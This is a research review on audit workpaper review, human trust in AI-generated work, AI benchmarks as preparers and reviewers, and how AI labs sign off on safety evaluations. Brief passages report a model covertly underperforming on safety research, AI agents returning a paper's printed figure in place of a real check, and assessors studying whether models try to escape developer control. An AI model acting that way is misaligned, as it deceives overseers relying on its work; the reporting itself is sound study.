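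Here, the evidence that electronic review does worse is stronger than the evidence about why. Reviewers who misjudge a memo may also be worse at judging the client, which could explain part of the link between the gap and the final judgment.

The result suggests that a reviewer should announce a meeting early. If the damage starts with what the preparer writes, a manager who decides to meet only after reading the finished file has already lost some of the benefit. The manager can still ask questions, but the preparer may no longer remember the answers.

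*Audit roles and the review process* (Ater, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 215 auditors from the Big Four and one other international firm: 88 partners and managers, 75 seniors and 52 staff auditors. Most reviewers and most preparers preferred to discuss review notes face to face. Reviewers tended to think that meetings worked well and helped people learn, while preparers mainly liked them because they reduced back-and-forth messages.

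A survey of preferences cannot show which method catches more errors, though here the preferences match the experimental results. The different reasons for these preferences matter if a firm is considering replacing meetings. Faster messaging might satisfy preparers, who want fewer exchanges, without teaching them anything. Ater and colleagues also concluded that preparers did not seem to recognise coaching as a main purpose of review.

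### Making reviewers account for how they review

Process accountability may help reviewers as well as preparers. *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence* (2010), a Virginia Tech dissertation, tested this by having some reviewers document their process.

Practising auditors completed an online review task for either a high-risk or a low-risk client. Those held accountable for their process found more errors than those held accountable for the outcome. They also read more of the information, took longer, and were less likely to agree with the preparer.

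Less agreement with the preparer is an improvement only where the preparer is wrong, since a reviewer who rejected everything would also agree less. The reviewers also found more errors, which makes indiscriminate rejection a less likely explanation. Because they spent more time, some of the benefit may come from reading more of the file, which a firm could also achieve by giving reviewers more hours.

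Among reviewers with process accountability, those given the high-risk client found fewer errors than those given the low-risk one. The dissertation suggests information overload as the reason, because high risk and process accountability each make people read more. Some participants left before finishing, and their follow-up answers pointed to overload. This is awkward for firms, which would most want the extra care on their riskiest clients.

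The dropouts make the results harder to trust. For example, if each group started with 50 auditors, of whom 40 would find three errors each and 10 would skim the file and find one each, both groups would average 2.6 errors. If all the skimmers in one group found the paperwork tiresome and quit, that group's average would rise to 3.0 although nobody had reviewed any better. The overload seems to have affected mainly the high-risk group with process accountability, so the comparison on the low-risk client deserves more weight.

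Psychologists have had mixed results with process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgment. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Many audit judgments are of this second, harder kind. For example, a payment that arrives after 90 days is a bad sign if the customer normally pays in 30, but not if the customer's contract allows 90.

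*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two other experiments, in which participants had to justify some of their judgments. Doing so only lowered their confidence and did not make them more accurate on either kind of task. Lower confidence might still be useful in reviewers, who tend to be overconfident about the errors they have found.

These results need not contradict the Virginia Tech experiment. In a typical judgment task of this kind, people already have all the clues, so they can improve only by combining them better. Reviewers can also improve by opening another document, and those who had to document their process did look at more information. If this explains the difference, process accountability should help most with errors that reviewers miss because they never looked at the relevant evidence, and less with errors they miss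 because they misunderstood what they read.

### A memory aid for reviewers

An experienced reviewer may know that a client's explanation could be wrong and still not think of the alternatives at the right moment. Ballou argued that this happens because reviewers have too much to attend to at once.

Ballou's participants were reviewers who specialised in financial services at two international firms. They reviewed an analytical procedure, in which the preparer compares the client's figures with what an auditor would expect and investigates any large difference. The danger is that the reviewer approves an innocent explanation when the accounts contain a material misstatement. Ballou cites an estimate that auditors at the largest firms then spent up to 46% of their detailed testing time on such procedures.

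Ballou varied whether reviewers received an aid designed to help them retrieve relevant knowledge from memory, and whether they were told to write review notes. The aid made reviewers less likely to approve a wrong explanation, while the instruction to write notes made them more likely to approve one. The two effects offset each other when reviewers had both.

A possible reason for the harm from review notes is that writing them used up attention the reviewers needed to consider other explanations for the figures. The harm is surprising because writing down objections might have prompted reviewers to argue against the preparer's conclusion, a possibility Ballou had considered.

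Firms can hardly stop writing notes, since preparers need to know what to fix, so the useful comparison is between notes alone and notes with the aid. Ballou's results imply that adding the aid would lower the risk to roughly what it would be without notes. Reviewers could also try listing other possible explanations before writing any notes, which might keep note-writing from interfering with their thinking, but Ballou did not test this order.

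Both effects were stronger among reviewers who were already more likely to accept a wrong explanation. Those reviewers worried more about the cost of extra tests and about other parts of the review, such as whether the documentation was complete and coherent. The aid may therefore help most when reviewers treat review mainly as a check on the file's presentation.

Before adopting a memory aid, a firm should also test it on cases where the client's explanation is true, to check whether it only makes reviewers more cautious.

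### A senior person in the room, and practice beforehand

Some changes concern the reviewer's surroundings and preparation more than the review itself. Carrasco studied what junior auditors lose when managers work from home and service centres take over the basic tests. Master's students were randomly assigned either to prepare tests of a company's investments or to review the same tests. All the students then reviewed a second company's file.

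About half of the students worked alone. The others shared the room with a woman playing an audit manager, who worked on something else, did not start conversations and would not review their work. The table shows how many of the eight seeded errors the students found on average.

| First task | Alone | "Manager" in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed similar work | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Prepared similar work | 0.68 | 1.57 |

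Students with the manager in the room found 1.30 errors on average, compared with 0.76 for those who worked alone. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is sizeable given that the manager said and did almost nothing. The students with the manager present also spent longer on the review, 18.2 minutes compared with 15.2. At the other group's pace, they would have found about 0.9 errors in that time, so they seem to have concentrated harder as well.

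Carrasco drew on the psychological theory of social facilitation, which holds that people try harder around others because they have learned to associate their presence with being evaluated. The students knew that the woman was only playing a role, which makes the effect more striking. But no student shared the room with a fellow student, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the woman's supposed rank mattered or whether anyone's presence would have had the same effect.

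Preparing similar work first helped reviewers find mechanical errors but made no clear difference to the total number found. Neither this preparation nor a manager's presence had a significant effect on finding conceptual errors. Since both groups missed more than four-fifths of the errors, it would be risky to assume that a manager's presence would help an experienced reviewer as much, because someone with three years of experience may already concentrate well alone.

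### Does coaching make reviewers find more errors?

A reviewer who spends time composing helpful questions to coach a junior might overlook errors. *Coaching Today's Auditors* examined whether these two purposes of review, coaching and catching errors, compete. Its participants were 132 audit seniors with an average of 33 months of audit experience. They reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities by a preparer called Sam, who had concluded that the client owed $194,318 more than it had recorded.

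The seniors could change the workpaper and leave notes for Sam. Two former audit managers then read each senior's notes and rated, from 1 to 10, how much effort the senior had put into Sam's development. Questions meant to make Sam think scored well, such as whether the unrecorded bills pointed to a weakness in the client's controls. An instruction to be more careful and redo the work scored badly. The average rating was 3.7, and no senior reached 8.

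The researchers varied two features, Sam's office and Sam's chance of returning, so every senior appears twice in the table, once for each.

| What the senior knew about Sam | Seniors | Average coaching score | Average errors found, of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the senior's own office | 65 | 3.63 | 1.11 |
| Works in an international office | 67 | 3.70 | 1.22 |
| Likely to return | 66 | 3.70 | 1.11 |
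| Unlikely to return | 66 | 3.63 | 1.23 |

The researchers concluded that seniors coach local and returning preparers more, although the averages barely differ. They based this on three linked findings. Seniors who expected the preparer to return saw more personal benefit in coaching, those who saw more benefit were more intent on helping, and those who intended to help wrote better notes.

Each link was statistically significant, but the effect across the whole chain was very small. The three links between Sam's expected return and coaching have standardised sizes of 0.21, 0.44 and 0.33, which multiply to about 0.03. In these data, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 points on the ten-point coaching scale and about 0.02 extra errors found per review.

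The published version of the study reports a stronger result. NC State's *Senior Staff Give More Constructive Feedback When They Think They’ll Work With* (2024) describes 136 seniors and four errors, so its measures differ from those in the table. Joe Brazel, one of the researchers, said the biggest influence on coaching they found was whether seniors expected to work with Sam again. When they did not, some corrected a mistake themselves without mentioning it. That fixes the file, but Sam will probably make the same mistake on the next audit.

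Coaching is more clearly linked to error detection. In the working paper, the two had a correlation of 0.35, so differences in coaching could account for about 12% of the variation in errors found (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The two purposes of review can therefore go together, but the correlation doesn't show that coaching makes reviewers more observant.

One reason for doubt is that both measures came from the same notes. A senior can explain why a large payment belonged in the sample only after noticing that Sam left it out, so finding errors could raise the coaching score.

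The researchers tried to rule this out with a statistical model in which coaching and error detection could each affect the other. Only the effect of coaching on detection was significant. But the model assumes that a senior's intention to help Sam affects error detection only through coaching, and a conscientious senior might both want to help Sam and look harder for errors.

Differences in experience are a less likely explanation, because the more experienced seniors did not coach significantly more. To settle the question, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers to coach, give everyone the same time, and compare the errors found. Coaching trains people, which is a good reason for firms to encourage it, but so far there is only weak reason to expect that reviewers who coach will catch more errors.

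### Do preparers act on review notes?

A reviewer who finds a problem still depends on the preparer to fix it. In *Closing the Loop*, Lambert and Agoglia (2011) studied this stage experimentally, varying how promptly the review took place and how the reviewer explained the reason for each note.

A reviewer can request the same work out of concern for either the conclusion or the documentation. For example, they might write a note asking the preparer to check more invoices because the client may owe more than it has recorded, or because the file doesn't yet contain enough support.

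Preparers put in significantly less effort when the review came late. By then, a preparer may be busy with another client and no longer familiar with the file, though the experiment did not establish that this explains the lower effort. When the review was prompt, the reason behind a note affected preparers' effort and performance. *Closing review notes*, the Lambert dissertation from which this research came, reports that preparers found the most errors when a prompt review came with notes about the conclusion.

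Reviewers may believe they already write the better kind of note. In the survey by Ater and colleagues, reviewers thought their notes were mostly about conclusions, while preparers saw messages about both conclusions and documentation. A manager who writes "please expand" may be worried about the conclusion, but the preparer could reasonably add two sentences and think the issue is resolved. The two groups also disagreed about what prompts a review to begin, which could cause delays.

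Late reviews also made preparers more likely to over-document, which included recording work they had not done. A reviewer who checks only that every review note has a reply would then approve a file that looks better but is no more reliable.

The tone of feedback may contribute to this problem. According to a research summary from the American Accounting Association, feedback that stresses performance can lead novice auditors to sign off on tests they have not done, especially if they are less receptive to feedback. The less receptive auditors performed better when feedback stressed learning.

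Piercey and Buchanan (2021), in *How Simple Changes to Language and Tick Marks Can Curtail the Ghost*, suggest, among other changes to the workpaper, making preparers write "I" when they record a test, so that a false entry becomes a false personal statement. Whatever the wording, a reviewer can check a preparer's reply properly only by reading the new evidence, such as invoices, as well as the sentence that mentions it.

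## What changes when an AI system prepares or reviews the work?

Telling reviewers that AI was involved in a piece of work has had different effects in different experiments. In some, reviewers left more mistakes uncorrected when they believed an AI system had made them. In others, they gave too little weight to sound AI-supported advice. AI systems can also act as reviewers. On one auditing benchmark, they improved workpapers on average but made some worse. In another study, the AI reviewers' findings depended partly on what the preparer had told them.

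### The same documents under three labels

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors, either job descriptions (for human resources managers) or budget documents (for finance managers).

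Managers in the same field all saw the same drafts, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly written them. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's organisational chart. The rest read that Alex, a human employee in the same position, had written them.

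On average, the label made no significant difference to how many errors managers caught. Managers given the AI-tool label caught about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups were within a percentage point of that. Auditors do about as well when they review human work.

The label made a difference only among the 23% of surveyed managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisational chart. The table shows this group's averages under the AI-tool label and the averages implied by the researchers' estimates for the AI-employee label.

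| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score, which also penalises false alarms | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score fell by about 16%. It did not fall when the same kind of manager believed Alex, the human employee, had written the drafts, so having a subordinate to blame does not by itself explain the drop. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the AI tool to a spreadsheet. People blame themselves for their mistakes in a spreadsheet, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may think Steve made the mistake.

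Many of the extra requests for another reviewer were sensible. Managers who asked for one earned a bonus if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost one if they had caught more. In this group, managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their performance more often under the AI-employee label. They checked less well under that label, but they also sent more of their weak reviews to someone else.

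The subgroup result is provisional, partly because it rests on roughly 60 managers per label. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists three characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups, none of which concerns organisational charts (the full analysis plan is not public). Companies that put AI agents on their charts also differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by daily AI use, industry or company size.

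The labels also said that managers had only "recently" started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked the tool's work more closely because it was new. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) is a magazine article about the study. BCG's summary of the article reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but leaves out the condition about organisational charts.

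### A wrong score from a colleague or an algorithm

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to revise a score that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a score of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the score to either a colleague or an AI grader.

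For some teachers, four of the answers were correct and the fair score was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, one answer was correct and the fair score was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one.

When the score was too harsh, teachers' final scores were an average of 1.38 points from the fair score under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased that distance by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. The teachers could have worked out the fair score from the list, so this looks more like reluctance to overrule the AI grader than failure to notice the mistake.

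When the score was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for the human label and 1.81 for the AI label. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the harsh-score result mainly to teachers who saw the algorithm as able and responsible. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both scenarios. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a score, so some teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice.

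The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these teachers and the rest are uncertain, but the data contain no evidence that familiarity with technology made teachers better at overruling a machine.

### Supervisors who did not know which reports used AI

In both experiments, participants were told who had done the work, but a reviewer on the job may not know. Adams and colleagues collected 354 evaluations of 80 police reports from 92 police supervisors, who did not know which reports officers had written with AI assistance. The supervisors had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years.

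The reviewers could not tell AI-assisted reports from the others better than chance. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, they judged the reports on clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, but the overall quality ratings did not differ, and they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

The lower rating for accuracy is suggestive at best. It was significant at p = 0.038, but the researchers estimated six differences, so it would not be very surprising for one to pass the usual threshold by chance. All six went against the AI-assisted reports, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the six were independent. The same supervisors made all the ratings, and someone who finds a report inaccurate will probably find it less useful too.

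The result on completeness is more worrying. The AI tool writes from a transcript, so its draft will leave out anything an officer saw but nobody mentioned. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete in this respect, yet approved them as often as the others.

Reviewers can sometimes recognise AI-written work. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. But the study had only four reviewers, and they knew they were supposed to look for AI authorship.

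### Auditors who discount AI-supported advice

The opposite reaction is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when the advice is good. Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022) reported an early example in auditing. According to Holmstrom and Peters's summary in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, auditors relied less on contradictory evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from a human specialist.

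Suppose a client values its loans at $50 million, and the audit firm's model values them at $45 million. An auditor who gives the estimate less weight because it came from a model will ask for a smaller correction than one who got the same estimate from a human specialist. Because the evidence is the same in both cases, the source must cause the difference. This comparison alone can't show which auditor is right, since auditors might also trust human specialists too much.

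Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with changing skill requirements*, looked for the cause in how auditors feel about their own skills. Firms now heavily emphasize AI and data analytics, areas where many experienced auditors consider themselves weak. The researchers predicted that these auditors would feel threatened and defend themselves by discounting advice from specialists who had relied more on AI.

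*How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments, whose results have since appeared in a journal. Experienced auditors from large firms in the Netherlands first wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill. They then worked on an apparently unrelated audit case that included high-quality advice based partly on AI. Those who had written about their weakest skill gave the advice less weight than those who had written about their strongest. The second experiment added a control group, who wrote about their journey to work.

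Writing about oneself for a few minutes doesn't affect whether the advice is correct, so if it changes how much weight an auditor gives the advice, some of the discounting is not a judgment about quality. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), by the same researchers, cites a survey in which 88% of auditors thought that AI tools risked undermining professional judgment. Some of that worry may be well founded. An exercise that makes auditors more receptive could also make them accept bad advice, which experiments that use only good advice would not reveal.

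### What decides between the two reactions

Much of the apparent conflict may come from what researchers gave people to review. Wiles and colleagues planted errors and Goulas and colleagues used a wrong score, so anyone who relied on the AI system's work did worse, whereas Peecher and colleagues used good advice, so anyone who relied on it did better. An experiment needs to include both right and wrong output to show whether people rely on AI too much, too little or indiscriminately.

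In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested how explanations of an AI system's advice affected 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnoses. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping the students tell good advice from bad.

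Whether such explanations are worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ 3.4 points, and the explanations do more good than harm as long as the advice is right more than about 52% of the time. But the average is the wrong measure for a reviewer, because the firm pays for review to catch the 10% of cases where the advice is wrong, and the explanations did harm in those cases.

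One person can also show both reactions at once. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, but also put in less effort when the AI prediction was confident. A reviewer like this would check less and then trust the result too much.

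*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) points to a related mistake among professional radiologists. Radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, but also treated them as independent of what they had already seen. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan that triples the odds of disease, and an AI system flags the same shadow. If the chance of disease was 10% beforehand, the shadow raises it to 25%. A radiologist who counts the flag as separate evidence triples the odds again and reaches 50%. The same person can therefore give too little weight to an AI system's new findings and too much to those that only repeat what they already know.

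The figure already on the page may also matter. Teachers changed a harsh score less when it was labelled as an AI system's than when it was labelled as a colleague's. In the study by Commerford and colleagues, auditors gave an AI system's evidence against an existing figure less weight than a specialist's. In both cases, people changed the existing figure less when an AI system was the source, whether of the figure or of the evidence against it. This idea doesn't explain why the label made no significant difference for lenient scores, and none of these experiments set out to test it.

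Warning people that an AI system makes mistakes may help them notice some. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were warned later said they had detected errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they thought there had been, and saying afterwards that one noticed errors is easier than correcting them. Reviewers who learned of a human preparer's personal feelings moved closer to that preparer's figure, so a general warning about errors may work better than one about a particular motive.

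### What AI preparers get wrong

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 45 workpapers from the audits of six invented companies. Each model attempted every workpaper eight times, using a blank template and the client's files. Licensed accountants checked the reference answers and the scoring rules, which cover about ten points per workpaper. A completed workpaper passes only if it satisfies the rules on every point.

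The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied 96% of the checks but passed only 69% of the time. The two figures are consistent, because a preparer with an independent 95.8% chance of getting each of ten points right would get all ten right in about 65% of papers (0.958¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The model passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the papers, so one good result is fairly weak evidence that the next will be good.

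Pass rates varied widely with the type of work. Averaged over all the models, 95% of attempts passed when the task was to check that a list of accounting entries was complete, compared with 8% for revenue and 4% for accounts receivable.

Auditors who examined what had gone wrong found four recurring kinds of error. Models added details to a table without considering the consequences, for example by including numbers in a column total where they did not belong. They looked only in the most obvious document and, when the information wasn't there, concluded that it did not exist. They checked what customers had paid against the client's own report even when a bank statement was available. When the files lacked the evidence a test required, models tended to complete the test with whatever was there instead of leaving it open. Most of these errors are conceptual, and a workpaper that contains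 them can look finished.

The models also explained at length how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this makes the models' work slower to review, which would reduce the potentially large time savings. The models typically took 7 to 12 minutes on papers that auditors estimated would take them 2 to 12 hours.

A reviewer who knows which model prepared a file may still not know how good the work is likely to be. GPT-6 Astra passed 24% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 71% at its highest. A reviewer also cannot assume that an AI preparer has done its best. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

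### AI systems as reviewers

Huang and colleagues also tested ten of the models as reviewers. For each of the 45 workpapers, they gave all ten the same version, which a randomly chosen model had completed. They told the reviewers to correct any errors and leave correct work alone. Each model reviewed each workpaper once.

The table shows the results after review, with each model's pass rate as a preparer for comparison.

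| Reviewing model | Papers that passed after review | Average share of checks satisfied after review | Pass rate when the model prepared the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before any review* | 28.9% | 87.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.2% | 94.6% | 69.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 46.7% | 91.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.2% | 89.9% | 40.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 42.2% | 90.5% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.8% | 89.6% | 33.1% |
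| GLM-5.2 | 37.8% | 89.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.6% | 88.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3% | 88.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3% | 90.4% | 43.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 89.4% | 28.9% |

Every model raised both averages. Claude Opus 5.5 increased the number of passing papers from 13 to 28 and reduced the number of failed checks by a little over half. Most of the other models reduced it by between a tenth and a quarter. These figures are not comparable with human reviewers' detection rates, because the models had to fix errors as well as find them, and any errors they introduced offset the ones they fixed.

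Some workpapers got worse, but how many can't be determined from the averages. A rise from 13 passing workpapers to 15 could mean that a model repaired two, or that it repaired five and broke three. When an audit reviewer writes a note, the preparer has a chance to object. These models changed the workpapers directly, so nobody could defend an entry that had been right.

The last column suggests that the models may have kept some of the errors in the work they reviewed. The four strongest preparers (Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) all produced fewer passing papers by reviewing than by starting from a blank template, while the other six produced more. With only one review per paper, differences of this size could be due to chance. If the pattern holds, a firm with a strong model might do better to have it redo the work independently and compare the answers.

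The test was also easier than a real audit. The client files were fairly tidy, and the scoring ignored parts of each workpaper where the files were untidy. A workpaper that passed could still contain errors outside the ten or so points checked. Several of the researchers work for Modus Audit, a company that supported the study.

### When the preparer tells an AI reviewer where to look

Human reviewers respond to how a preparer presents the work, and AI reviewers seem to as well. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used AI agents to check whether the code for 36 conference papers produced the reported results. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist for its tables and figures, 133 in all, saying which command to run, what output to expect and what could not be reproduced. One agent examined the code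 and ran what it could, a second checked its assessment, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

This led to 20 requests for clarification or repair on ten of the papers. To see how much the authors' statements mattered, the researchers repeated the check on those ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones.

| | Completed checklist | Blank checklist |
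|---|---|---|
| First repeat (39 results) | 22 | 28 |
| Second repeat | 25 | 29 |
| Third repeat | 21 | 27 |
| Judged to need action by the authors | 68 of 117 (58%) | 84 of 117 (72%) |

Fewer requests could mean fewer false alarms or more missed problems, and the study has no independent count of real problems to show which. It has examples of both. An author's note that the full data are private prevents a pointless request. But one checklist included an instruction to assemble a table from saved results, and the agent followed it in all three repeats. One agent with a blank checklist instead traced the numbers to their source and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

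The authors' statements occasionally counted against them. One checklist named a script that was missing from the submission, and the agent asked for it every time. In one of the checks with a blank checklist, the agent noticed the same omission but accepted it. The submission included the code for training the model and making its predictions, and the agent treated the missing calculations and plots as additional analysis.

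These authors did not seem to be trying to mislead anyone, but a preparer who was could probably exploit the same weakness. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier test of an AI assistant that assessed authors' checklists for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The assistant gave more favourable assessments when the explanations in the checklist were rewritten, even though the papers had not changed. In another study they cite, AI agents that could not reproduce a result because materials were missing sometimes returned the number printed in the paper, a form of over-reliance in which the preparer's answer replaces the check.

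Human reviewers caught some of the agents' mistakes. After the authors responded, the agent recommended closing 15 of the 20 requests. Reviewers closed two of the other five without asking the authors for anything more. In one of these, the agent had reported that a calculation was missing, but the reviewer found it elsewhere in the submitted code.

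## How far do the audit findings carry over to sign-offs on AI safety evaluations?

Findings about how people read a colleague's work probably carry over to AI developers. Like an audit reviewer, someone who reviews a safety evaluation depends on the evidence the preparer chose to collect, and often sees the preparer's conclusion before forming a view. Findings about rank are less likely to carry over, because they come from a profession whose managers once did the junior jobs themselves. A few findings could reverse, including the finding that people become more cautious when they expect a review.

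### Who prepares, reviews and approves

OpenAI's chain of approval looks much like an audit firm's. Specialists test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the framework, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

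In audit terms, the specialists prepare the work, the advisory group reviews it and the leadership signs off. The board committee is harder to place because oversight can come after a decision, whereas an audit's quality reviewer has to agree before the report goes out.

The framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. How the company organises the specialists is less clear. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, into existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each area report to its head of safety.

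Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which set out the risks from its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk. Anthropic changed its scaling policy in April 2026 so that the Trust could also ask for an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate rules on choosing outside reviewers and on the access they get.

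Anthropic also reviews its own reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a draft of one of these internal reviews, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Google took part in a pilot that METR ran with four developers in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The pilot concerned the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, so it does not show who approves an evaluation at Google DeepMind.

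Published policies mostly describe committees and their powers. The public cannot see the review notes, how long each reviewer spent, or whether members of the Safety Advisory Group look at the evidence before hearing the testers' conclusion. In the audit experiments, details like these affected how well review worked.

### Where outside assessors come in

Until autumn 2026, outside assessors worked mostly from what developers chose to send them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed the model through an API, worked under a confidentiality agreement, and needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from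 it.

Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require redactions in a few fixed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

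OpenAI announced four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Size or length | Subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
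| METR, at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in fixed categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to escape their developers' control | Redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

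*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for the other two organisations, METR and Goodfire. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's role is closest to an audit reviewer's, because its staff will read evaluations that others designed and ran. They will also give the board committee an unredacted version of their findings. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access.

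In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the assessors' access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. If the critics are right, the assessors will depend heavily on the written file.

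### Deadlines for testing

The public evidence on deadlines is mostly indirect. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Testing that late leaves the developer little time to fix any problems found, and the evaluators cannot observe what happened earlier in training.

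Extra time can change a finding. OpenAI at first thought that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model had reached that level. A sign-off in the interim would have relied on the tentative finding.

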